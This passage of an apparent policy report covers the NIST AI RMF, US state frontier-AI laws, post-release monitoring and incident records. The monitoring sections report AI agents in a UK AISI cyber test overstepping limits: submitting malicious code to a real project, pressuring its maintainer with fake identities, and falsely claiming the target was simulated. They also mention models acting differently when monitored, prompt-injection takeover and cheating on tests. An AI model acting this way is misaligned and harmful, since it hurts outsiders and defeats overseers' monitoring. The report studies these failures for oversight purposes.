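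| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, with a yearly independent audit | None | Framework and audit duties begin 1 January 2028 |
| Texas, HB 149 | Following a recognised framework can support a defence | Generative AI Profile | In force |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Following a recognised framework would have supported a defence | AI RMF | Repealed before it took effect |

The California, New York and Illinois laws place their main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. An insurer that only builds on such a model has no duties under these laws, but it can read what its supplier must publish.

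California requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't mention NIST or require developers to adopt any particular standard. Brookings, a think tank, overstates the requirement in a summary saying that frameworks "must show alignment with national and international standards". A developer could plausibly meet the requirement by explaining how it had considered the AI RMF and why it had incorporated only a few parts.

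New York's wording is slightly stricter. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects. The state's financial regulator can also make further rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that regulator has been a leader in cyber security enforcement for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. It could ask for more information than California does, and might eventually ask for a clearer account of the standards a developer follows.

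The other nine subjects overlap heavily with the AI RMF. The pairs below come from reading the two texts side by side.

| What the framework must describe | Closest AI RMF outcome |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Map 1.5, on risk tolerance |
| Mitigations | Manage 1.3, on responses to high-priority risks |
| Reviews before deployment or extensive internal use | Manage 1.1, on whether to proceed |
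| Third-party assessments | Measure 1.3, on independent assessors |
| Updates to the framework | Govern 1.5, on periodic review |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Measure 2.7, on security and resilience |
| Responses to critical safety incidents | Manage 4.3, on tracking and recovering from incidents |
| Internal governance | Govern 2.1, on roles and responsibilities |
| Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | No outcome specific to internal use |

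A developer with good AI RMF records should be able to write much of its California framework from them. A California framework would supply less of what the AI RMF records need, because the state laws cover a far smaller range of harm. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

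The earlier example of attacks on small firms falls outside this definition. Even if all 1,000 attempts succeeded and caused £2 billion of harm, each attack would be a separate incident costing £2 million. Criminals would also be directing the attacks, so the model would not be acting without human oversight. A developer could therefore describe its handling of catastrophic risk fully without mentioning this harm, whereas under Map 5.1 it would record the harm's likelihood and size.

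### How the laws treat outside tests

A large developer in California must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report, which can be part of the system card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". An AISI or CAISI test would fit under that last item. New York and Illinois have the same requirement.

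A developer might satisfy this requirement with one sentence stating that AISI tested the model for two weeks. The insurer would learn more if the developer also named the model version, summarised what AISI found and explained what it changed in response. None of the three laws requires developers to say whether an outside finding affected the decision to release. Developers may also remove details to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security, so the report could omit the results of a classified test. They must explain the nature of any removal and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit.

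The laws deal more directly with commitments that developers drop without announcing it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so a company that removed its capability thresholds from a published framework would have to explain why. The rule wouldn't have applied to xAI's thresholds, which were only in a draft.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies under these laws and a trivial share for the largest. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could harm it far more than the fine by damaging its reputation.

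These penalties may encourage companies to make vaguer commitments. A company can be penalised for breaking a promise such as "we will pause deployment if the model reaches this score", but it can hardly break "we may consider a pause". SaferAI's researchers found that most developers already use phrases like the second for important decisions, and they note that what counts as violating a framework is still legally unclear. New York's demand for detail encourages more specific commitments, but a detailed description can still leave the final decision open.

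### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further than the other two states' laws by requiring an annual independent audit.

From 2028, a large developer has to hire an auditor with access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of published documents and any other material it reasonably needs, though the developer may require the auditor to work on site and limit the notes it takes.

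The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The report also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

An audit is much better evidence of practice than a framework, because an auditor can find missed tests that a reader of the framework alone could not. If a developer promises to run a set of cyber tests before each release and releases five models in a year, the auditor can ask for five sets of results and check that each set predates its release. If only four exist, the developer has broken its promise, and the public report should say so unless the developer has a lawful reason to redact it.

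But the auditor checks compliance with the law and with the developer's own framework, neither of which sets a limit on risk. If the framework allows the developer to release a model after "considering" a bad result, the auditor may find the developer fully compliant for doing just that. The law also doesn't require the auditor to test the model. The insurer could treat a clean audit as evidence that its supplier keeps its promises, but it would still have to judge whether those promises are strong enough.

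The first reports cannot appear before 2028, and the laws may change before then. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that California's and New York's laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". California's law states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. An organisation that uses a supplier's transparency report as evidence should keep its own copy, since the supplier may not always have to publish one.

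The states could also let federal rules replace some of their own. California and New York may let a developer report incidents under a federal law or guidance document instead, if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Illinois would let a developer comply with such a document instead of the state's whole act, provided the document also requires comparable independent audits. The AI RMF would be a poor candidate in its present form because it sets no reporting deadline and does not require an audit.

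### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas is the only state in the table whose current law names a NIST document. Its law, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025), covers anyone who develops or deploys AI for use in the state, so it applies to many more companies than the three frontier laws. It prohibits, for example, developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully.

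A company that discovers its own violation may have a defence, depending on how it made the discovery. It can't be found liable if it discovered the violation through any of these routes:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person;
- testing, including red teaming;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework.

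The NIST condition in the Texas law's defence applies only to internal reviews. A company whose red team finds the violation can use the defence without following NIST. A company that adopted the AI RMF but never discovered the violation would get no help from this part of the law, so articles that describe the law as protecting any company that adopts the framework overstate it.

It is also unclear what "substantially complies" means. The Profile contains more than 200 suggested actions, and a company could reasonably skip many because they don't suit its product. Texas doesn't specify how many actions a company must carry out, or which ones matter most. Because the company must follow "the most recent version", its compliance could also lapse when NIST revises the document. Its best evidence of compliance would probably be a dated record of each action it took and its reasons for omitting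 the others.

The defence may not come up often. Most of the law's prohibitions on private companies depend on intent, and a company usually knows what it intended without a review, though a review might reveal that one team had deliberately built something unlawful without telling senior managers. The attorney general must also give 60 days' notice before suing, and a company avoids a lawsuit if, in that time, it corrects the violation, documents the correction and changes its policies to prevent another.

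The AI RMF would be more useful to the insurer for answering the Texas attorney general's questions. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask a company which metrics it uses to evaluate its system, what limitations it knows of, and how it monitors the system after deployment. An insurer that keeps good records under Measures 2.1, 2.5 and 2.4 would already have most of the answers. The law's section on discrimination doesn't apply to insurance services that insurance laws on unfair discrimination already cover.

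Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given the AI RMF a more prominent role. Dhiman notes that it recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence. To use the defence, according to Plural Policy's *SB24-205*, a company would have had to both comply with a designated framework and take specified measures to discover and correct violations. A company that had complete AI RMF records but ignored a violation would therefore have had no defence.

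Colorado's 2024 AI act will never take effect, Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original was due to take effect on 30 June. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, repeals and rewrites the 2024 act's part of the state's code. It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools materially influence important decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

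Colorado's courts therefore never had to decide what counts as complying with the AI RMF, which would have been difficult because the framework sets no threshold for compliance. Guides that still recommend the AI RMF as protection under the 2024 Colorado law are out of date.

### Claims about adoption

Most organisations that use AI have no duty to publish anything about the AI RMF, so it is much harder to find out how many follow it. Dhiman calls the framework "widely adopted" and writes that it is increasingly an expected baseline for US agencies and in procurement, without giving figures for either claim. Both claims may well be right, but they do not show how many organisations use the framework or how they use it.

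"Adopted" is a particularly vague word for a voluntary framework. A company could say it has adopted the AI RMF whether it mentions the framework once in a policy or keeps test evidence for all 72 subcategories.

Readers may see the claim that 40% to 60% of Fortune 500 companies have adopted the framework. Before repeating the figure, they should find the survey behind it and check how many companies answered. If a survey went to all 500, only 50 replied, and 30 of those said yes, the headline figure would be 60%. The margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way if the 50 were effectively a random sample, but companies with an AI risk programme are probably more willing to answer questions about one. Without any assumption about the other 450, the survey shows only that the true share is between 6% and 96%.

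Researchers surveying companies would learn more by asking when a test result last delayed or stopped a release than by asking whether the company uses the AI RMF. An answer with a date is still self-reported, but it describes something the company did. Maturity models, which rate each practice on a scale from absent to thorough, also give more detail than a yes or no. If the assessor reads only policies, though, the rating still measures only what the company has promised to do.

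An auditor can get closer to actual practice by sampling. The auditor could choose ten systems from an organisation's inventory (Govern 1.6) and ask for the test records of each (Measure 2.1). If four systems had no records, the organisation would not be following its own policy consistently, even if it had said otherwise in a survey. Sampling works for government agencies and insurers as well as frontier developers, and the auditor doesn't need to be an expert in AI.

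Even a reliable measure of adoption would not show that the framework reduces harm. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they record could make the safer company look worse. Suppose one insurer follows the AI RMF, and its claims assistant makes 10 harmful errors a year, of which the insurer detects eight. Another doesn't follow the framework, and its assistant makes 20, of which the insurer detects four. The first insurer's assistant makes half as many harmful errors, but the insurer records twice as many incidents. A fair comparison would need an estimate of the errors each insurer missed, for example from an independent review of a random sample of claims.

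## Monitoring deployed systems and learning from incidents

Monitoring means observing and measuring a system after release, for as long as it is in use. A test before release describes only one version at one time. When an insurer deploys an AI assistant, the number of errors it detects depends on its monitoring.

### What the AI RMF covers after release

Under Measure 2.4, the organisation monitors how the system and its components behave in production. Under Measure 3, it tracks risks over time, including risks it did not foresee (Measure 3.1), and gives users and other affected people a way to report problems and appeal against decisions (Measure 3.3). Under Manage 4, which covers the response, it carries out a plan for appeals, human override, incidents, recovery, changes to the system and its retirement (Manage 4.1), and tells the people affected about incidents and errors (Manage 4.3).

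For the claims assistant, the insurer could meet Measure 2.4 partly by having a claims handler review a random sample of decisions each week. Under Measure 3.3, a customer whose claim the assistant rejects could ask for a person to review it. NIST wants such feedback "integrated into AI system evaluation metrics", so the insurer should count each successful appeal as an error by the assistant, not just record it as a complaint.

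Testing before release can't replace monitoring. Suppose the insurer tries the assistant on 500 claims and finds no serious errors. With no failures in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or up to 600 serious errors on 100,000 claims a year. This limit holds only while conditions stay the same. A flood could bring in claims unlike any in the test, the supplier could update the model, and fraudsters could learn which stories work.

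Developers have the same problem with their own models. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour review before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long tasks on a network are hard to test thoroughly in a day. The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary, but that staged release, live monitoring and incident handling should become the main means of control. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model at one company, but long tasks are hard to test with any agent.

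### What makes monitoring difficult

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the problems that practitioners run into. Their report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, came out in March 2026. It draws on three online workshops that CAISI held in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies at one, 26 invited outside experts at another, and 157 people at the largest. (These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250.)

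CAISI staff also reviewed 87 papers. They started with 23 and found more by following references and asking workshop participants. They kept a paper if it described real monitoring or improved the methods for measuring deployed systems. To draft the categories, the staff sorted the early papers themselves, had three language models do the same, and combined the results. They revised the draft after hearing from participants, and two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements into six categories. The middle column below applies each category to the insurer.

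| Category | What the insurer could check | A difficulty that Rao and colleagues recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether decisions are still correct | Correct answers to compare with are scarce, expensive or late |
| Operational | Whether the service is running and responds quickly | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Whether claims handlers correct the assistant or just approve what it suggests | Few studies cover how people and AI systems influence each other |
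| Security | Whether hidden instructions in documents can take the assistant over | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether decisions follow insurance law | Rules vary from place to place and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether one group of customers does worse overall | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any single case |

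Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while the reverse was true for security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. But counts of comments don't show how common or serious each problem is. All the material dates from before July 2025, a year before the incidents described below.

Some difficulties affect every category. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring, and many said they didn't know what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. Monitoring costs money and requires skilled staff. Reading customers' conversations more closely reveals more failures but exposes more personal information. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute because most people ignore them and unhappy users are the most likely to answer.

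Companies also tend not to share what they know about deployed systems. A developer doesn't know how people use its model inside other companies' products unless those companies monitor that use and report it. The insurer can see what happens to a claim but not what happens inside the model, and the supplier has the reverse problem. Neither has much incentive to publish its failures.

Workshop participants also wanted thresholds for how far performance can change before someone has to act. It is hard to set a good threshold without reviewing many decisions. Suppose the assistant normally gets 2% of decisions wrong and a model update doubles this to 4%. If a claims handler reviews 100 random decisions a week and raises the alarm at five errors, there will be false alarms in about 5% of weeks before the update, and the handler will raise the alarm in only 37% of weeks after it. Reviewing 400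 decisions a week, with the alarm at 14 errors, takes four times as much work but reduces false alarms to about 3% of weeks and detects the change in about 73%. The insurer could instead combine four weeks of smaller samples, but it would get the warning later.

Rao and colleagues set out to document problems, and they don't specify how often to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation or who should do the work. The AI RMF doesn't settle these questions either. An insurer could review ten decisions a year and claim to monitor its assistant, but it would probably miss a doubling of the error rate.

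### NIST's mathematical proof

NIST (2026) announced on 9 June that a mathematical proof supports a move to a "continuous-monitor-and-update" security model for AI. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

Gödel showed that if a system of rules for proving statements about numbers never leads to a contradiction, and a computer can check whether a proof follows the rules, some true statements will have no proof. Adding one of those statements as a new rule still leaves others without a proof. The parallel in security would be a fixed set of protections that always has a gap, where closing the gap creates a new set with a gap of its own. If the parallel holds, no defence is ever finished, and someone has to keep looking for gaps and closing them.

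Such a result depends on its assumptions. Gödel's theorem applies to rules that can express both addition and multiplication, so it doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition alone, which is simpler. Some AI tools may also be simple enough to check completely. If a tool has three questions with ten possible answers each, the insurer can test all 1,000 combinations, but it can't test every message customers might write to an assistant.

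Even where the assumptions hold, proving that a gap exists doesn't show how hard it is to find or how much harm it could do. Testing before release is still worthwhile, because it finds some gaps before attackers do. The proof doesn't show that monitoring will be enough either, because a monitor is also a fixed set of rules between updates, and an attack may succeed before anyone notices it. The insurer could cite the proof as a reason to have a monitoring plan under Manage 4.1, but not as evidence that its plan works.

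### AISI's cyber test of July 2026

AISI has studied AI after release, looking at how people use chatbots and at the monitoring that AI companies run internally. AISI staff member Merlin Stein reviewed drafts of NIST's monitoring report. Some of AISI's most useful evidence about monitoring comes from a failure in one of its own tests.

In late July 2026, while comparing two of its simulated networks, or cyber ranges, UK AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

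In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Several of AISI's choices made this possible. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions for the intended solution.

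AISI was slow to detect the unsanctioned activity but quick to respond. The activity began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, so for up to three days outsiders were protected mainly by their own caution. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but that rate can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

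Sharing between agents also makes a test's scores less reliable, because an agent may do better with another's help than it would alone. An organisation that received scores from such a test should record the problem under Measure 2.13, which covers whether its tests are effective, before using the scores.

### Why the model's explanations were a poor guide

UK AISI and Anthropic shared their findings with each other, then published separate investigations on 23 October. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that the institute also wanted to study alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs and adds that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

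Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give AISI's full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. Before each replay, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but with 16 such edits it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models in the experiment often attacked after giving similar answers, although for some of them the gap between answers and behaviour was smaller or unclear when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

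Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human developer who uses such an assistant could have the same file.

This matters because many monitors read a model's reasoning, and a plausible excuse written there can make a bad action look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about an earlier incident, in which its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5.

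The insurer should therefore base its alerts on what the assistant does. A payment above the assistant's limit should raise an alert whatever reason the assistant gives. The assistant's answer to whether it would ever exceed the limit is weak evidence, since the models in AISI's experiment often gave the right answer and then did the wrong thing.

The replays are also limited because a model that recognises a simulation may act differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason, and they think recognition may partly explain why the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, since some models also say this in real use. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is doing its own review of the incident.

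### Other tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI had made a similar disclosure on 21 July, a week before AISI found its problem, according to iTnews. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A review of the attack pointed to a lack of visibility into AI agents, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. In *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, Alspach (2026) sees a new element in AISI's later case, where an agent tried to deceive real people without anyone telling it to.

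In Anthropic's case, the weak point was a supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

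Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A fourth incident, from January, was found only in August because the search had left out some relevant transcripts. The company then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Using Claude to review its own transcripts has a weakness, because it might accept the same poor excuses. The gap in the first search is a bigger lesson for monitoring, because a better reviewer would still not have seen the missing transcripts.

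### Whether the AI RMF covers dangerous tests

All these incidents began in tests whose purpose was to find risks. Several AI RMF outcomes apply to them.

| Outcome | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 4.3 | Testing, identifying incidents and sharing information | AISI reviewed its runs and published what it found |
| Govern 6.1 and 6.2 | Risks from third parties, and plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems | Anthropic's partner supplied misconfigured tests |
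| Manage 2.3 | Responding to a risk nobody had known about | AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines |
| Manage 4.3 | Tracking incidents and telling those affected | AISI notified GitHub, the code-sharing site its agents had used, and worked with it to notify users |

Most of this concerns what an organisation does after something goes wrong. Govern 6.1 could have prompted Anthropic to check its partner's tests beforehand, but it would not have helped AISI, which had chosen to allow internet access. No outcome in the Core specifically calls for an organisation to estimate the harm a test could do before running it. Measure 2.6 sets a limit on residual risk for the system "to be deployed". Measure 2.2 protects people who take part in evaluations, but the maintainer had never agreed to take part in one.

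The framework can also be read more broadly to cover the risks of testing, since Govern 4.2 has teams document the risks of the AI technology they "design, develop, deploy, evaluate, and use". An organisation that already treats a test as a use of AI will find enough in the framework to manage the risk, but the wording is less likely to help one that hasn't thought of it. Even AISI, which specialises in dangerous capabilities, says it didn't revisit its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved. NIST could address this in its revision by adding one sentence on assessing and limiting the risks of a test in advance.

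Until then, an organisation can treat a risky test as a small deployment, with written limits, live monitoring under Measure 2.4, and a named person who can stop it under Manage 2.4. To test whether a fraudster could trick its assistant into paying out, the insurer should use a copy with no connection to real bank accounts, customer records or email.

AISI has made similar changes. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber ranges. When it reported the incident, AISI was adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, checks that each task has a solution within the rules, and the fine-grained network controls it already used in its other evaluations. By the time of iTnews's report, it had also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

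### What counts as an incident

The American guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices include giving agents only the access they need, telling them clearly what is off limits, preparing ways to shut them down quickly, and testing the controls before relying on them. They address dangerous tests much more directly than the AI RMF does. They carry reference codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so an organisation that files its records by AI RMF subcategory will probably have to match the practices to those subcategories itself.

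The guidance also defines a "control incident". This is one in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits on its task or undermine human oversight. It can be a control incident even if nobody outside the organisation suffers. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident but did not. The insurer might apply the definitions like this:

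| Event | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The assistant makes a large payment it has no authority to make, and nobody told it to | Control incident |
| It tries to do so, but the payment system blocks it | Near-miss |
| It makes the payment because a fraudster hid an instruction in a document | Cyber security incident |
| It wrongly rejects a valid claim | Ordinary error |

Manage 4.3 covers both incidents and errors, so all four events belong in the insurer's records. Recording only control incidents would omit the last two rows, which may be the most common problems for an insurer. Labeling the four events separately would show whether the assistant is exceeding its limits by itself or being tricked by other people, since these two problems need different remedies.

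NIST's older guidance on cyber incidents has a gap here too. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explains that its working definition fits cases where AI is the victim or target, but in the July tests AI agents were the attackers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating that guidance as future work, along with collecting evidence and dividing responsibilities more clearly among developers, deployers and users. Those responsibilities matter to the insurer because an investigation might need both its claims records and the supplier's logs.

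Another gap may be in an organisation's ability to respond to incidents, which Japan AISI suggests also evaluating. The insurer could stage a false payment and time how long staff take to notice it and switch the assistant off. The result would be evidence for Manage 4.1 that a written plan can't provide.

### Records that others can use

What an incident record should contain depends on its purpose. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange that helps everyone prevent harm, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body. For a formal notice, the organisation needs to know when it discovered the incident, because the state laws on frontier developers set reporting deadlines. For information sharing, the cause and any near-misses are more useful. The record should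 also include when the problem began, because the time between start and discovery measures how well monitoring works. That gap was about three days in AISI's case and about seven months for Anthropic's January incident.

Under Map 5.1, public incident reports can help an organisation estimate the likelihood and size of an impact. Anyone counting these reports should first check what each entry covers. The AI Incident Database records the AISI case as a single entry, *Incident 1633*, but the case involved two models, ten runs and 19 actions. The entry also gives the start date as 26 July, a day later than AISI does. According to Rao and colleagues, each public database uses its own criteria, and workshop participants thought that incident monitoring depends too heavily on news coverage. A rise in entries may therefore reflect growing interest in AI among journalists, even if AI systems fail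 no more often than before.

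## A worked example of carrying an evaluation into a risk record

To judge whether anyone could have prevented an incident, an organisation needs both a record of what went wrong after release and a record of what it knew beforehand and why it went ahead. The two cases below follow one test result into this second kind of record. Both cases and all their figures are invented, including the results credited to AISI. In the first, a developer decides how to release a model. In the second, a bank builds on that model through an online interface.

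### A rule written before the test

The developer has promised extra protections for any model that can complete half of a certain class of cyber tasks. On 40 such tasks with ten tries each, its model scores 60% (95% interval: 49% to 71%), so the 50% threshold lies just inside the interval.

Someone who wants to release the model quickly can point out that the true score may be below 50%, and someone who is worried can reply that the best estimate is 60%. Both are right, so the developer needs to decide beforehand how it will interpret such a result. AISI wrote in 2024 that it wanted to define in advance which results would count as above a threshold. It was already approving its methods, its scoring and a draft of its report before it got access to a model. It left only the final prompts and settings until later, because testers tune those once they have the model.

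The developer's rule has three parts:

1. If the upper end of the interval is below 50%, the model has not reached the threshold.
2. If the lower end is above 50%, the model has reached it.
3. In every other case, the developer acts as if the model has reached it, until further testing satisfies part 1.

An interval from 49% to 71% falls under part 3, so the developer must add the protections. If it had promised to act only when the lower end was above 50%, it could have released the model without them over a single percentage point. It would also have had a reason to run small tests, because a smaller test widens the interval and so reduces its lower end.

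Under the three-part rule, uncertainty counts against release. With 40 tasks and ten tries at each, a model has to score below about 39% to clear the threshold. That limit rises to about 42% with 80 tasks, and to about 45% with 400 tasks tried once each. A developer that wants to release a borderline model therefore has a reason to pay for more tasks. A framework document from METR (2025) similarly bases safety margins on how uncertain the results are.

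The rule also has to cover repeat tests. A model whose true score is exactly 50% has about a 2.5% chance of clearing any one test by luck. If the developer could run four separate tests and keep only the lowest score, the chance would be nearly 10%. The developer should therefore pool all its valid runs. Suppose a second set of 40 tasks gives a score of 38%, with an interval from 27% to 49%. That result would clear the model on its own, but pooling it with the first set gives a score of 49% and an interval from 41% to 57%, so the protections stay. The developer should also check whether the second set was simply harder, because luck would rarely produce a gap of 22 points.

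### When AISI gets a different score

The developer has also given AISI access to the model. Two weeks after the internal test, AISI reports that the model solved 90% of 50 private cyber tasks of about the same difficulty, 30 percentage points above the developer's own score. The two teams compare their methods before discussing which score is right.

| Check | Developer's test | AISI's test | What the developer finds |
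|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release candidate | Version from three weeks earlier | The earlier version scores 61% on the developer's tasks, so the version matters little |
| Safeguards | On | Off | The model refused in 20 runs, so outright refusals cost at most 5 points |
| Tools | Command line | Command line and a debugger | The logs can't settle this |
| Computing budget | 2.5 million tokens per run | 10 million tokens per run | 48 failed runs hit the limit, which cost at most 12 points |
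| Scoring | Share of all tries that succeed | Share of tasks solved at least once in ten tries | By AISI's method, the developer's own score would be 80% |

Most of the gap comes from how the two results were scored. In the developer's test, the model solved 11 of the 40 tasks every time, 21 some of the time and 8 never, so it solved 32 at least once. Scored by the developer's method, AISI's result would be 72%, with an interval from 63% to 81%. That leaves a gap of 12 points, which could be due to chance in the choice of tasks.

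NAAIMES, the international network of institutes, advises evaluators always to score outputs in the same way when they compare results. It is less strict about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. The developer should therefore convert the two scores to one scoring method, but it has no reason to ask the AI Security Institute (AISI) to copy its settings. Some of the remaining gap may never be clearly explained, since AISI acknowledges that elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

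The developer can still test whether AISI's settings matter by using them on its own 40 tasks. It has to repeat all 400 runs, including the successful ones. About half the tasks had mixed results, so if it repeated only the failures, some would succeed even if the new settings made no difference. The full repeat gives 68%, with an interval from 57% to 79%. The model has now reached the threshold under part 2 of the rule.

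The developer should act on the highest valid result rather than average its original 60% with AISI's 72%, because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues, a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do. If AISI had scored the model at 35%, the developer could not have used that score to avoid the protections.

"Valid" matters here, because models sometimes cheat. Somebody has to read the transcripts of successful runs before a high score counts.

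The comparison also shows a flaw in the developer's first test. The threshold concerns what a determined attacker could get from the model, but the testers left the safeguards on and set a small budget. The rule should have specified the safeguard and budget settings along with the 50% figure.

### One evaluation, eleven entries

The developer now fills in its risk record. The relationship column uses NIST's labels for supportive mappings.

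| AI RMF subcategory | Evidence | Who produced it | Relationship | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5, risk tolerance | The 50% threshold and the three-part rule | Risk committee | Example of | Why 50% marks unacceptable risk, and not 30% |
| Map 5.1, likelihood and size of impacts | Estimates of attackers, attempts and losses | Threat analysts | Example of | Reliable data on attempts |
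| Measure 1.3, independent assessors | AISI's cyber result of 72% | AISI | Example of | A date for the next outside test |
| Measure 2.1, test records | Task list, settings, code and logs | Testing team | Integral to | AISI's private tasks |
| Measure 2.3, performance in conditions like real use | None from this evaluation | Nobody yet | None | A test of ordinary use with safeguards on |
| Measure 2.6, residual risk within tolerance | The interval of 57% to 79%, compared with 50% | Testing team | Precedes | The risk that remains once the protections are on |
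| Measure 2.7, security and resilience | Two attacks on the safeguards | AISI, then the developer's red team | Example of | A repeat of AISI's attack after the repair |
| Measure 2.13, whether the tests work | Transcript review and a check that each task is solvable | Reviewer from another team | Example of | Evidence that the tasks predict real attacks |
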